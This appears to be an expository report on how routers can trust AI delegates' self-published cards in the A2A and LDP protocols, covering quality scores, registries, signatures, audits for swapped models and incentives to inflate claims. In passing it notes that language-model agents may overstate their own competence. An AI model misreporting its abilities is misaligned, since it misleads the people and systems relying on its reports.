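# Who should vouch for AI delegates: self-declared, measured and certified claims about identity, ability and cost

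## What a delegate's card says and who can fill it in

Delegation between AI systems means that one system hands a task to another. The system that takes on the task is the delegate, which consists of an AI model with its instructions and tools. A router, which can be a few lines of code or a language model, decides which delegate gets the task. The provider, the person or organisation that runs the delegate, publishes a card, which is a machine-readable record of what the delegate is, what it can do and how to reach it. The card may be the only information a router has about a delegate it has never dealt with before. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), describes the card as self-asserted and as the sole trust anchor for everything that follows between the two agents.

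Suppose a planning agent preparing a company's contract renewal needs a summary of the termination and liability clauses in the old agreement. It can choose among three delegates, none of which it has used. Each delegate's card has a quality score from 0 to 1 for how well the delegate does a kind of task. The first delegate is a reasoning model with a score of 0.85 and a typical response time of 5 seconds, the second is a coding model with 0.80 and 4 seconds, and the third is a small model for quick classification and extraction with 0.55 and 1 second. In a routing experiment, *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) gave these scores and times to qwen3:8b, qwen2.5-coder:7b and llama3.2:3b, three small models that run on a single desktop machine.

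The planning agent cannot tell from the numbers whether a provider guessed the 0.85, ran a test to get it or paid somebody else to run one. It also cannot tell whether the model that answers will be the one on the card.

### The Agent Card in A2A

Google released A2A in April 2025 as an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. It gave the standard to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the project. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

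To join, a provider only has to put one file, the card, at a fixed path on its own web domain. There is no admission step. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), an agent "exists" once its card is up. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) describe how the router, which they call an orchestrator, fetches the cards from a list of provider addresses and copies their free-text entries into the context of a language model. The model then decides which agents to call, and no human reads the cards at any stage.

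Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data format, lists 14 fields for an agent's card. Eight are required: name, description, the interfaces where clients can reach the agent, version, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. The other six cover the provider's name and website, two kinds of login requirement, a link to documentation, an icon and a set of digital signatures.

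Two of the compulsory field names can mislead. "Version" is the provider's version number for the agent, which need not change when the model inside does. "Capabilities" are protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its answer piece by piece. The agent's abilities go under "skills", where each entry needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may include sample requests. Google Cloud defines skills as behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at", but the format has no field for how likely. According to Ghumare, a routing agent reads the skills when deciding whether to send work at all, which makes the sample requests closer to product copy than to documentation.

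The A2A card has no field for the underlying model, for a price or for measured reliability. The protocol omits the model by design, because it treats the agent at the other end as opaque and keeps its tools, memory, model and internal plan out of view. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes an A2A card that lists pricing and verifiers along with capabilities, but version 1.0 defines neither pricing nor verifiers. A provider can declare an extension to the protocol and put extra parameters there, but this only helps with routers that can read that extension.

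The signature is optional too. It lets a router confirm that a particular key holder published the card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain a false description. If the provider of the small extraction model signs a card that lists "expert summaries of legal contracts" as a skill, the router can confirm who made the claim but not whether it is true.

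### What the LLM Delegate Protocol adds

The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) puts much of the missing information on the card. Prakash, of the Indian School of Business, designed it on the premise that a router can choose better when it can identify each model. Docs.rs' *ldp protocol*, the software's documentation page, describes LDP as a layer above A2A, which sits above the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

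An LDP identity card has more than 20 fields in four groups. The identity group includes the model's family, name and version, the version of the software that runs it, and a weights fingerprint, a short code that identifies the model's exact set of learned numbers. The security group holds a public key, the legal jurisdiction and the data-handling policy. The capabilities group includes details such as how much text the model can take in at once, and each capability has its own quality score, median response time and cost hint. The behavioural group has a reasoning profile, a phrase such as "deep-analytical" or "fast-practical", and an overall cost profile.

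The specification, Docs.rs' *ldp-protocol 0.2.0*, has a sample entry for the capability "reasoning" with a quality score of 0.85, a median response time of 5,000 milliseconds and a cost of "medium". The cost hint can only be "low", "medium" or "high", so a router can't use it to estimate the bill unless all providers use the same thresholds. The quality score is less exact than it looks because the specification defines it only as a score for the capability and gives no unit. One provider's 0.85 could be the share of test questions its model got right, and another's could be an impression.

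The specification also requires each delegate to serve its own card from its own address, so whoever runs the delegate controls what the card says unless some further arrangement prevents it.

Prakash tested whether the extra entries help when they are honest, and found no statistically significant difference in answer quality. The test compared three ways of routing over the pool of three models, with 30 tasks for each and a language model marking the answers from 1 to 10. Routing by LDP card averaged 6.80, matching on skill names in the A2A manner 7.43 and random choice 6.95. Prakash's main explanation is that with only three delegates, random choice already picks the best one a third of the time. The LDP router was faster on easy tasks because it sent them to the small model, averaging 2.9 seconds against 34.8 under skill matching. Over all 30 tasks, though, LDP routing was the slowest,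 averaging 85.6 seconds against 67.4 for skill matching and 42.2 for random choice.

These times are much longer than those on the cards, where the slowest model has a typical response time of 5 seconds. Some of the gap may arise because a mean can be well above a median and hard questions draw long answers. But a gap this wide suggests that the response times on the cards did not describe the work the models went on to do, even though nobody in this experiment had a motive to misstate them.

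### A simple routing rule, and what one wrong entry does to it

A router seldom wants quality alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a trade-off among competing aims such as quality, cost, speed, privacy and certainty, where better performance usually means higher fees. The simplest rule that captures any of this takes two entries from each card:

score = quality − λ × cost

The router picks the delegate with the highest score. In that score, λ (lambda) is the amount of quality the router will give up to save one unit of cost. In the contract clauses example, cost is the response time in seconds and λ is 0.04, so the planning agent would accept a 0.04 drop in quality to get its summary one second sooner.

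| Delegate | Quality on card | Seconds on card | Score | Score if the small model's card has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (qwen3:8b) | 0.85 | 5 | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Coding model (qwen2.5-coder:7b) | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Small model (llama3.2:3b) | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 − 0.04 = 0.51 | 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71 |

If the cards are accurate, the planning agent picks the reasoning model. But if the small model's provider claims a quality of 0.75 when the true quality is 0.55, an inflation (claimed minus true quality) of 0.20, the small model's score rises to 0.71 and it wins. The planning agent then saves 4 seconds, worth 0.16 at its own exchange rate, but loses 0.30 in quality, so it ends up 0.14 worse off than with the reasoning model. An inflation smaller than 0.14 would not have changed the choice.

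A wrong cost entry changes the same sum by λ times the error. Suppose the coding model's card lists a response time of 3 seconds when the true figure is 4. Its score rises from 0.64 to 0.68, which is enough to win, but the harm is only 0.01 because the two leading delegates were nearly level. The small model could not win this way, since it would score only 0.55 even with a response time of zero on its card.

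The formula does not include identity, but an error in identity can make both of its entries, the score and the response time, wrong. If the provider of the reasoning model runs the small model behind the same card, the router still computes 0.65 and sends the clauses, but it gets work of quality 0.55. The score and response time on the card still describe the reasoning model, although the small model now does the work.

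How much any error matters also depends on λ. With these cards, the reasoning model wins when λ is below 0.05, the coding model wins from there to about 0.083, and above that the small model wins with an honest card. The rule also assumes that the quality score applies to the task. The coding model comes within 0.01 of winning a contract law job because of a score that Prakash gave it as a specialist in code.

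### Four possible sources for a score

In the routing experiment, Prakash, who designed the system, filled in the cards from what was already known about the models. That works in a laboratory where one person owns every delegate. The paper leaves open whether the entries should be self-declared, measured or externally certified in production.

A follow-up paper, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), begins to address this question by adding a label called claim_type to the quality score. The label has four possible values.

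- self_claimed: the delegate reports the score itself, and nobody outside has validated it.
- runtime_observed: the LDP software works the score out from the delegate's recent calls, and gives the latest ones more weight.
- issuer_attested: a trusted third party, for instance an organisation's evaluation service, has verified the score. The entry has to identify that party and show how recent the check is.
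- externally_benchmarked: an outside benchmarking service has run the delegate through a standard set of tasks.

A self_claimed score is a self-declared claim, whether the delegate or its provider entered it. Both runtime_observed and externally_benchmarked scores are measured claims. A runtime_observed score reflects whatever work came in recently, so a delegate with no customers has no record. An externally_benchmarked score comes from giving every delegate the same questions, which may not resemble contract clauses. An issuer_attested score is a certified claim, which a third party called a certifier (also known as an attester or issuer) checks and signs.

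Prakash adds two cautions about reading the labels. First, each label applies to a single skill, so a delegate may have a benchmarked score for writing code but only a self-declared claim about creative writing. Second, a label can go out of date, because a provider can update or retrain a model after it is certified. The card then shows the earlier version's score. This is called drift, a change in what a delegate can do while its card stays the same.

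The label applies only to quality scores. The model name, response time and cost hint have no equivalent, so a router cannot tell a measured response time from a self-declared one. The delegate also serves its own card, so a provider willing to invent a score could presumably label it "issuer_attested" as well. Only a signature that the router can trace to the certifier would rule that out, and Prakash lists claim signatures, expiry rules and a way of identifying issuers among the work still to do.

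*Pramana* (2026), a design for checking claims between agents, makes a similar division. It extends A2A, whereas Prakash argues that a separate protocol is needed because an extension gives delegates no way to negotiate or to verify each other's claims. In Pramana's family of extensions, a capability that an agent claims for itself counts as a citation with the agent as its own source and has weak grounding, while one that a third party has probed counts as a measurement and has strong grounding.

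### Other grounds for trusting a delegate

Trust in a delegate doesn't have to come through its card, although labeling the card's scores is based on the assumption that it does. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways agents can come to trust each other, and only some of them involve a statement about the delegate.

Two of the six, the claim and the brief, are statements. A "claim" is the agent's description of itself, and Hu and Rong's leading example is the A2A card. It takes almost no effort to produce, and it can cover things that no outsider could keep up with, such as whether the agent is free at the moment. A "brief" is a signed credential, usually from a third party. In the contract case, it might be a certificate that the reasoning model passed a test on legal summaries. The issuer may be careless or under the influence of those it certifies, and a credential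 can stay valid after the good behaviour that earned it has stopped.

"Reputation" combines earlier clients' experiences into a rating. It can track a delegate's quality over time and covers work too subjective for a formal test, but new delegates start without one, and a provider can inflate its rating with fake identities. A runtime_observed score resembles a reputation built only from one system's own calls, so fake reviewers can't affect it, but it draws on far fewer reviews. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, a public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold a delegator sets for a given task. A delegate with an excellent record can still fall short of what a company requires for its liability clauses.

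"Proof" replaces the statement with evidence that a router can verify by computation. For example, a secure region of a processor might attest which program ran, which could settle all or part of an identity entry. Proof is little help in judging whether a summary is good, because it needs a specification to check against, and Hu and Rong note that an agent can correctly prove it carried out a harmful policy.

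The remaining two, "stake" and "constraint", don't fill in any entry on a card or make the 0.85 more accurate. Under stake, the provider puts down a deposit and forfeits it if the delegate misbehaves, which makes a false entry more expensive for the provider if somebody detects it. Under constraint, the router limits what the delegate can reach. The planning agent could send only the clauses, with the company's name removed and no access to its mail, so that a false entry would do less damage.

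Hu and Rong find that A2A relies mainly on claim and constraint, with briefs provided through the ordinary certificates that secure web connections. They analyze designs and older research on trust but ran no experiments, so their paper describes the options without showing how well any of them works.

### Identity, ability and cost compared

A card contains different kinds of facts, and a source that is reliable for one may be useless for another. The provider knows which model it runs but may not know how well that model summarises liability clauses, so it can report a false score out of ignorance as easily as out of greed. The delegate is not necessarily a better source. Hu and Rong warn that language-model agents may hallucinate competence.

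Cost also has two parts, the price and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually bill). The provider sets the price and so knows it exactly, but the number of tokens depends on the task, and nobody knows it until the work is done. Prakash concedes that even then a delegate can misreport its usage. Tomašev and colleagues propose a protocol extension in which the delegator announces a task before assigning it and interested delegates answer with signed bids. Their sample bid gives an estimated cost of 5 dollars in digital currency and an estimated time of 300 seconds, and it has a bond of 50 cents and an expiry date.

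Errors can also hurt the provider. A score that is too low helps its competitors, and one threat that Tomašev and colleagues list is a client that falsely reports failures to drive a rival out of the market.

| Entry | Who knows the truth? | Who gains from an error? | How fast does the truth change? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (which model answers) | The provider, and any company that hosts the model for it | A provider that charges for a strong model and runs a cheap one | At once, whenever the provider swaps or updates the model | With difficulty, since the router normally sees only the answers |
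| Ability (quality on a kind of task) | Nobody, until someone tests the delegate on that kind of task | The provider if the score is too high, its rivals if it is too low | With any change to the model, its instructions or its tools | Yes, at the expense of running and marking test tasks |
| Cost (price, tokens, response time) | The provider for the price; nobody beforehand for tokens and time | A provider whose stated cost is too low | Price when the provider revises it; tokens with each task; time with the load on the machines | Time and the final bill, yes, after the event; token counts only in part, because the provider reports them |

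## Checking which model stands behind a card

A router that relies on a card listing "qwen3:8b" as its model assumes that the stated publisher issued the card, that qwen3:8b answers at the address, and that the model's configuration is the same as when somebody last assessed it. The configuration includes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the instructions and the tools. Cryptography can show who published the card in a fraction of a second. To find out which model answers, an outsider needs to send dozens or hundreds of test requests, or needs a provider willing to use special hardware. An outsider can often detect that the configuration has changed, but can seldom tell what changed.

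### Who published the card

A provider that signs its cards has two keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it gives out. Its software reduces the card to a short digest and signs the digest with the private key. The router recomputes the digest from the card it received and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the card has changed. A key is only a long number, so the router also needs a registry of names to find out whose key it is.

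*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype registry modelled on the domain name system, which turns web names into network addresses. The design has five steps.

1. Domain control. The provider claims a name such as contracts.example.com, and the registry checks that it controls that domain. It can use ACME, an internet standard under which the applicant publishes a value that only the domain's controller could put there.
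2. Certificate. A certificate authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to that name.
3. Transparency log. The registry records the registration and the certificate's fingerprint in a public log, so nobody can replace either without leaving a trace.
4. Connection. The router looks up the name, checks that the certificate matches the signed domain records, and opens an encrypted connection on which each side proves that it holds its private key.
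5. Revocation. The lookup service drops agents whose registration has expired or been withdrawn, and a central root warns it about registries that have themselves become compromised.

In the prototype, registration took an average of 58 milliseconds and discovery took 25 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to skip these checks. A client may still skip some of them, because the basic level of authentication leaves out the log and the signed domain records. Only the most advanced level includes both.

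No agent registry of this kind is an adopted standard yet. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification, run as a Linux Foundation project, that links domain names, certificates and transparency records. Its sample entry, for payments.example.com, shows that the name is bound to a domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. Developers can already run a reference implementation, but the project calls its specifications drafts under active development. The project claims only to verify identity, and each application decides what an agent may do. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), in the *ARD Specification*, describe how to discover agents and tools, including how to bind an entry to its publisher. Two of the three work at Google and Hugging Face, but the specification is still a proposal, at version 0.91.

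The most detailed scheme of verification tiers comes from *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), but it has the weakest standing. The specification is an informational, individual internet draft for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP. Hood describes it as an early working draft, and it expires on 30 December 2026. Anyone may submit an internet draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force asks people to cite one only as work in progress.

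Hood defines three tiers of agents. An agent in Tier 1, "Verified", has passed one of three checks at registration: control of a domain, inclusion in a transparency log, or control of both a domain and a blockchain address. For an agent in Tier 2, "Org-Asserted", the provider has named an organisation without proving the connection. The agent must display a warning and, without a further certificate, may do little more than query documents and knowledge. Tier 3 is for experiments and stays out of the public registry.

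Two of the rules weaken the tiers. Hood treats all three Tier 1 checks as equally strong, although the log check does not require the registrant to control any domain. A log entry shows that a record is public and unaltered, which is weaker evidence about who is behind it than control of a company's known domain. The other rule requires the server to use any tier stated in the agent's own identity document, even when the registration record has a different one. The server then sends that tier with its responses, where a router may read it, so a provider could replace a checked tier with a self-declared one. To avoid this, a router should read the registration record itself and compare the key that signed it with its own list of trusted issuers, which the draft also allows.

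Even a perfect registry would leave a card's contents unchecked, because a signature can be valid on a false card. A log has the same limit. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, argue for shared ledgers as a basis of trust between agents, but concede that a ledger cannot determine whether the information recorded in it is true. A signature does let the router trace a claim to whoever signed it. If the reasoning model's provider signs a card that lists qwen3:8b but serves a different model, a customer who finds out has evidence that the provider cannot easily disown.

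### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Providers have reasons to serve a different model from the one on the card. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a smaller model is cheaper to run and that a provider under heavy load may divert requests to whichever model is available. A delegate's provider may itself be misled about which model it is serving, since it may rent the model from a reseller.

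The classic test compares two piles of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, about ten times each. They then measured how alike any two answers to a prompt were by counting the positions at which both had the same character. From these counts they computed a distance:

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

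Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If the same model wrote both sets, the service's answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble one another, and the distance is close to zero. The tester can check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the two sets together many times and recomputing it. An audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive service. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

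The method needs a reference version of the claimed model. The tester can download the weights of an open model such as qwen3:8b, but can only use a closed model through its developer's official service.

Comparing single answers directly would be simpler, but it fails even with random sampling switched off. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 questions, comparing several services with their own local copies of two models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical tests like Gao's from checks that depend on a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Checks that use a shared seed require the provider's cooperation.

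### Fingerprinting by probe questions

A fingerprint test can suggest which known model a service is using. The tester puts a set of probe questions to many models, then looks for the one whose answers most closely match the service's.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap, an existing fingerprinting tool, to test "shadow APIs". These unofficial resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. They tested eight models at each of three popular services.

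In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 55 probes in mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and had each model show its reasoning in a fixed format. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. In trials on official services, the classifiers averaged 0.968 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

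Asking for random numbers also works as a probe, because language models produce them with biases that differ from model to model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random digits or coin flips and classify the strings it returns.

The most relevant probe for delegates may be which tools a model chooses. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. With 20 such situations and 50 trials of each, the frequencies of these choices distinguished every pair among 36 models and versions, 630 pairs in all. A provider's own instructions affect this test far less than they affect tests on text, but the tester must be able to offer the model a list of tools. A delegate behind an A2A address normally has its own tools and doesn't expose them,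 so the test suits a provider checking its supplier better than a router checking a delegate.

### What the audits found

Researchers have applied these tests to live services, where an endpoint is an address at which a company serves one model.

| Audit | Services tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints at nine companies, serving four open Llama models | 11 differed from the weights Meta had released |
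| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 failed the fingerprint test; another three gave the right model but an unusually loose match |
| Lin and colleagues, published 2026 | Ten commercial gateways, nine of which offered GPT-5 | Between 13% and 97% of a gateway's "GPT-5" answers looked like GPT-5, and under half did at three gateways; the official service had 97% |
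| Zhang, Zhang and Qin, published 2026 | 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model | The two providers' answers were distinguishable in 14 pairs |

Gao's test reacts to any change in the output, including a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting, so these shares are not rates of fraud. The 14 distinguishable pairs seem to reflect differences in precision and software rather than swapped models. Some changes were large, though. One company's copy of the smallest Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

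The evidence from the shadow APIs looks more like substitution, because the fingerprints often matched a cheaper model. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, and at two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B. Both matches are small open models. But the supposed GPT-5 at those two resellers scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a hard mathematics contest, which is unlikely for a model with 9 billion parameters. Perhaps the resellers sent the contest questions to a stronger model, or perhaps the fingerprint was wrong. On six test endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps, but such a small trial is weak evidence of its accuracy on resellers with unknown set-ups. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between price and loss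 of accuracy, so buyers could not protect themselves by paying more.

The sample is also narrow. Most of these services are resellers and gateways, and the shadow APIs violate the developers' terms. Nobody has run a comparable audit on delegates with A2A cards, so the rate of model substitution among them is unknown.

### Quantised copies and partial routing

A quantised copy is the hardest substitute to catch because it is nearly the same model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance level. In earlier work, the same approach had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues also found that Gao's test rarely detected quantised versions of smaller models.

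This matters less if the copy works as well as the original. In the same study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when quantised. But quantisation lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%, so a router can't safely treat a quantised copy as equivalent to the original.

A provider can also mix models, for example by sending 80% of requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheap one. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers were substituted, Gao's test flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one.

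Zhang, Zhang and Qin work out how many requests it takes to catch a mixture. Let ε be the fraction of requests that go to the substitute, and let q be the probability that the substitute's answer is one the real model would almost never give. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in m requests is

1 − (1 − εq)^m

If a provider sends 10% of requests to a different model, and half of that model's answers reveal the switch, 59 requests give a 95% chance of catching the provider. If the provider switches only 5% of requests, it takes 119, roughly twice as many. When the two models are so alike that no single answer reveals the switch, halving the fraction quadruples the number of requests needed. In a trial on mixtures of 17 commercial models, the researchers excluded 54 of the 272 pairings as too hard to separate. For the others, 80 requests caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time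 on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for detecting when another model writes a small fraction of a service's answers. The tester downloads the model named on the card and computes how surprising each answer is under that model, compared with the model's own output. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A few such answers among many ordinary ones suggest that another model wrote those few.

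With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in total, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. Two older tests, calibrated in the same way, never detected the 10% substitution in the settings where the company compared them. But the new test detected none of the 10% mixtures under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. It is also designed to accept some quantised copies as honest, and it cannot test a closed model because it needs the weights.

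A provider can also treat the auditor differently from other customers. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the real model. If a delegate sells summaries of contracts, its provider could easily spot a request for a string of random digits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

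These checks are all harder with a delegate than with a bare model. The planning agent in the contract example sees a finished summary, which the delegate may have produced with long hidden instructions, a search tool and several drafts. A difference between that summary and what qwen3:8b produces on a laptop therefore proves very little about which model the delegate uses.

### Hardware attestation

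Hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the text. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The provider loads the model into this area, and the chip computes a digest of the software and weights, then signs the digest with a key the manufacturer built in. The router compares that digest with the one published for qwen3:8b. The identity card in the LLM Delegate Protocol has a field for a weights fingerprint, but without evidence of this kind the fingerprint is just another self-declared claim.

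The slowdown from the sealed area looks tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the sealed version produced 943 tokens per second, about 3% fewer than the 971 produced without sealing. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They tested only one small model on one chip, so the slowdown might differ for a large model spread over many chips.

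Adoption is the bigger obstacle. The provider needs the right hardware and has to offer attestation to its customers. Somebody has to publish trustworthy digests of the weights, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the software that runs them. The router also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. A delegate that rents its model from another company gains little from attesting its own machine, because that attestation covers only the program that forwards the request. The company that runs the model would have to provide the attestation.

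### The same model under other instructions

The simplest check is to ask the delegate what model it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open models 500 times each and got, at best, a family name and a developer. When asked about size or quantisation, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure. The researchers also told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in their instructions that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Lin and colleagues left such questions out of their probes because instructions can change the answers this way. A self-reported name depends on the model's training and instructions, and the provider controls the instructions.

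A delegate with the right name and weights may still differ from the one somebody assessed, because instructions alone can change a model's text. Wang and colleagues compared models given the kind of hidden instructions that providers add with the same models without those instructions. Gao's test wrongly identified a different model in 67% of cases, a test based on word ranks did so in 53%, and the tool-choice test in 7%. These figures show that the text changed, but they don't show that it got worse.

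Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a case where the work did get worse, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. On a set of medical exam questions, the official service scored 83.8% and the resellers about 37%. On legal questions, the resellers were 40 to 43 points behind. The researchers conjecture that the resellers served the real model but switched off or cut its reasoning before answering, to save money. If so, a single setting reduced accuracy more than many model swaps would have. A router that had confirmed the model's identity and looked up its published scores would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the service it was buying.

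Outsiders can at least check whether a delegate has changed since its assessment. Gao and colleagues note that the reference answers in their test can come from the same service at an earlier date. The planning agent could keep the answers from the day of the assessment, repeat the prompts later and compare the two sets. This requires neither the model's weights nor its name, so it works even if the delegate discloses nothing about its model. Only a new test of ability can show whether a change is an improvement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating a few probes daily or every few thousand requests, because a service that passes once may switch models the next day. But repeated prompts could help a provider recognise an audit, so it is safer to mix them with ordinary work.

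A provider that wants to be open about changes could sign a digest of its whole configuration, including the weights, instructions, tools and settings. If the instructions changed, the digest would change too, without revealing what they were. The digest would still be self-declared unless attested hardware computed it.

### What goes wrong in the routing

When another model does the work, the router credits the score to the wrong model. In the contract example, suppose the reasoning model's provider secretly sends a fraction ρ of its requests to the small model. Average quality falls to 0.85 − 0.30ρ and average response time to 5 − 4ρ seconds, so with λ at 0.04 the true score is 0.65 − 0.14ρ. The coding model, at 0.64, becomes the better choice once ρ passes about 7%, but even at 10% the planning agent loses only 0.004 by staying with the reasoning model. Substitution at rates that tests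 tend to miss therefore does little harm on average. The average is a poor guide for liability clauses, however, because at 10% one summary in ten comes from the small model, whose quality is 0.55, and the planning agent can't tell which.

If the router records results by model name, bad summaries from the swapped delegate also lower its estimate of qwen3:8b for every provider. Honest providers of that model then lose work.

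One model listed as several delegates causes a different error. A registry check ties each card to a domain, but one provider can own many domains. If a router chooses at random among three delegates from three providers, each provider gets a third of the work. If one provider then registers three more cards for the same model, it owns four of the six cards and gets two thirds of the work. Copies also make second opinions less reliable. If three independent delegates each misread a clause 20% of the time, a majority of them is wrong in 10.4% of cases. Three copies that make the same mistakes are wrong in 20% of cases, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

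Fingerprints and shared mistakes can both help to find such copies. On the medical questions, the three shadow APIs agreed with the official Gemini on almost exactly the same share of answers, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A common supplier would explain this, but the researchers say they can't establish the cause from performance alone. It isn't dishonest for competing providers to use the same model, and they may not know that they do. But a router meant to collect independent opinions should count their answers as one opinion.

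Finally, a provider can keep a trusted name after changing the model behind it. Hood's verification tiers rest on checks at registration, and a certificate normally stays valid until its expiry date unless the certificate authority revokes it first. Replacing qwen3:8b with a cheaper model doesn't cause either to lapse. Providers can also close, as four of the 17 shadow APIs had by the time the researchers wrote up their audit. If a closed company's domain lapses, the next owner can pass a fresh domain check under the old name. A router that stores scores by domain would then apply the old score of 0.85 to the new owner's delegate. Storing scores by a digest of the configuration would prevent this, because the new delegate's digest would have no score.

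## Using quality scores that delegates set themselves

A provider can raise a self-declared score at no cost by editing one number on its card. If routers send each task to the delegate with the highest score, the edit brings in work. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, describe a simple version of this problem. A buyer asks several agents how likely each is to succeed at a task, hires the one that gives the highest probability, and pays it a fixed sum for success and nothing for failure. If an attempt costs the agents nothing, every agent reports a probability of one, because a higher answer can win the job and can never reduce the payment.

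Once every provider claims the maximum score, the scores carry no information, and breaking the tie at random is the same as blind routing. A router can do worse than blind routing when only some providers inflate their scores, because honest providers then lose work to those that inflate.

### When the top claim is worse than a random pick

Suppose a router looks only at quality and always picks the highest claim. It gets the true quality of whichever delegate made that claim. Blind routing sends each delegate an equal share of the tasks, so on average it gets the mean true quality of the pool. The difference between the two is

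gain over blind routing = true quality of the top claimant − mean true quality of the pool

Following the top claim therefore does harm exactly when the delegate who made it is below average, however accurate the other claims are. Nine honest scores out of ten give no protection if the tenth is false and is the highest.

A lie also has to be large enough before it makes routing worse than choosing at random. A below-average delegate wins only if it claims more than the best delegate does, so if the best delegate is honest, the inflation must exceed the gap between the best delegate's quality and the mean. In the contract example, the three models have true qualities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.73. If the coding model's provider claims 0.90, the router gets 0.80 instead of 0.85, which is still better than choosing at random. If the small model's provider claims 0.90, the router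 gets 0.55, which is worse.

When the router also weighs cost, including response time, the small model wins if its provider inflates its quality score by just over 0.14, compared with more than 0.30 when the router considers quality alone. Providers of lower-cost delegates can exaggerate less because their delegates start with an advantage. The small model's true score of 0.51 is 0.09 below the average of the three delegates, so the router again does worse than blind routing.

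### The market for lemons

In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies a model from economics to agents that advertise their abilities, to explain which of them have most to gain from inflating their quality scores. The model comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, such as the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

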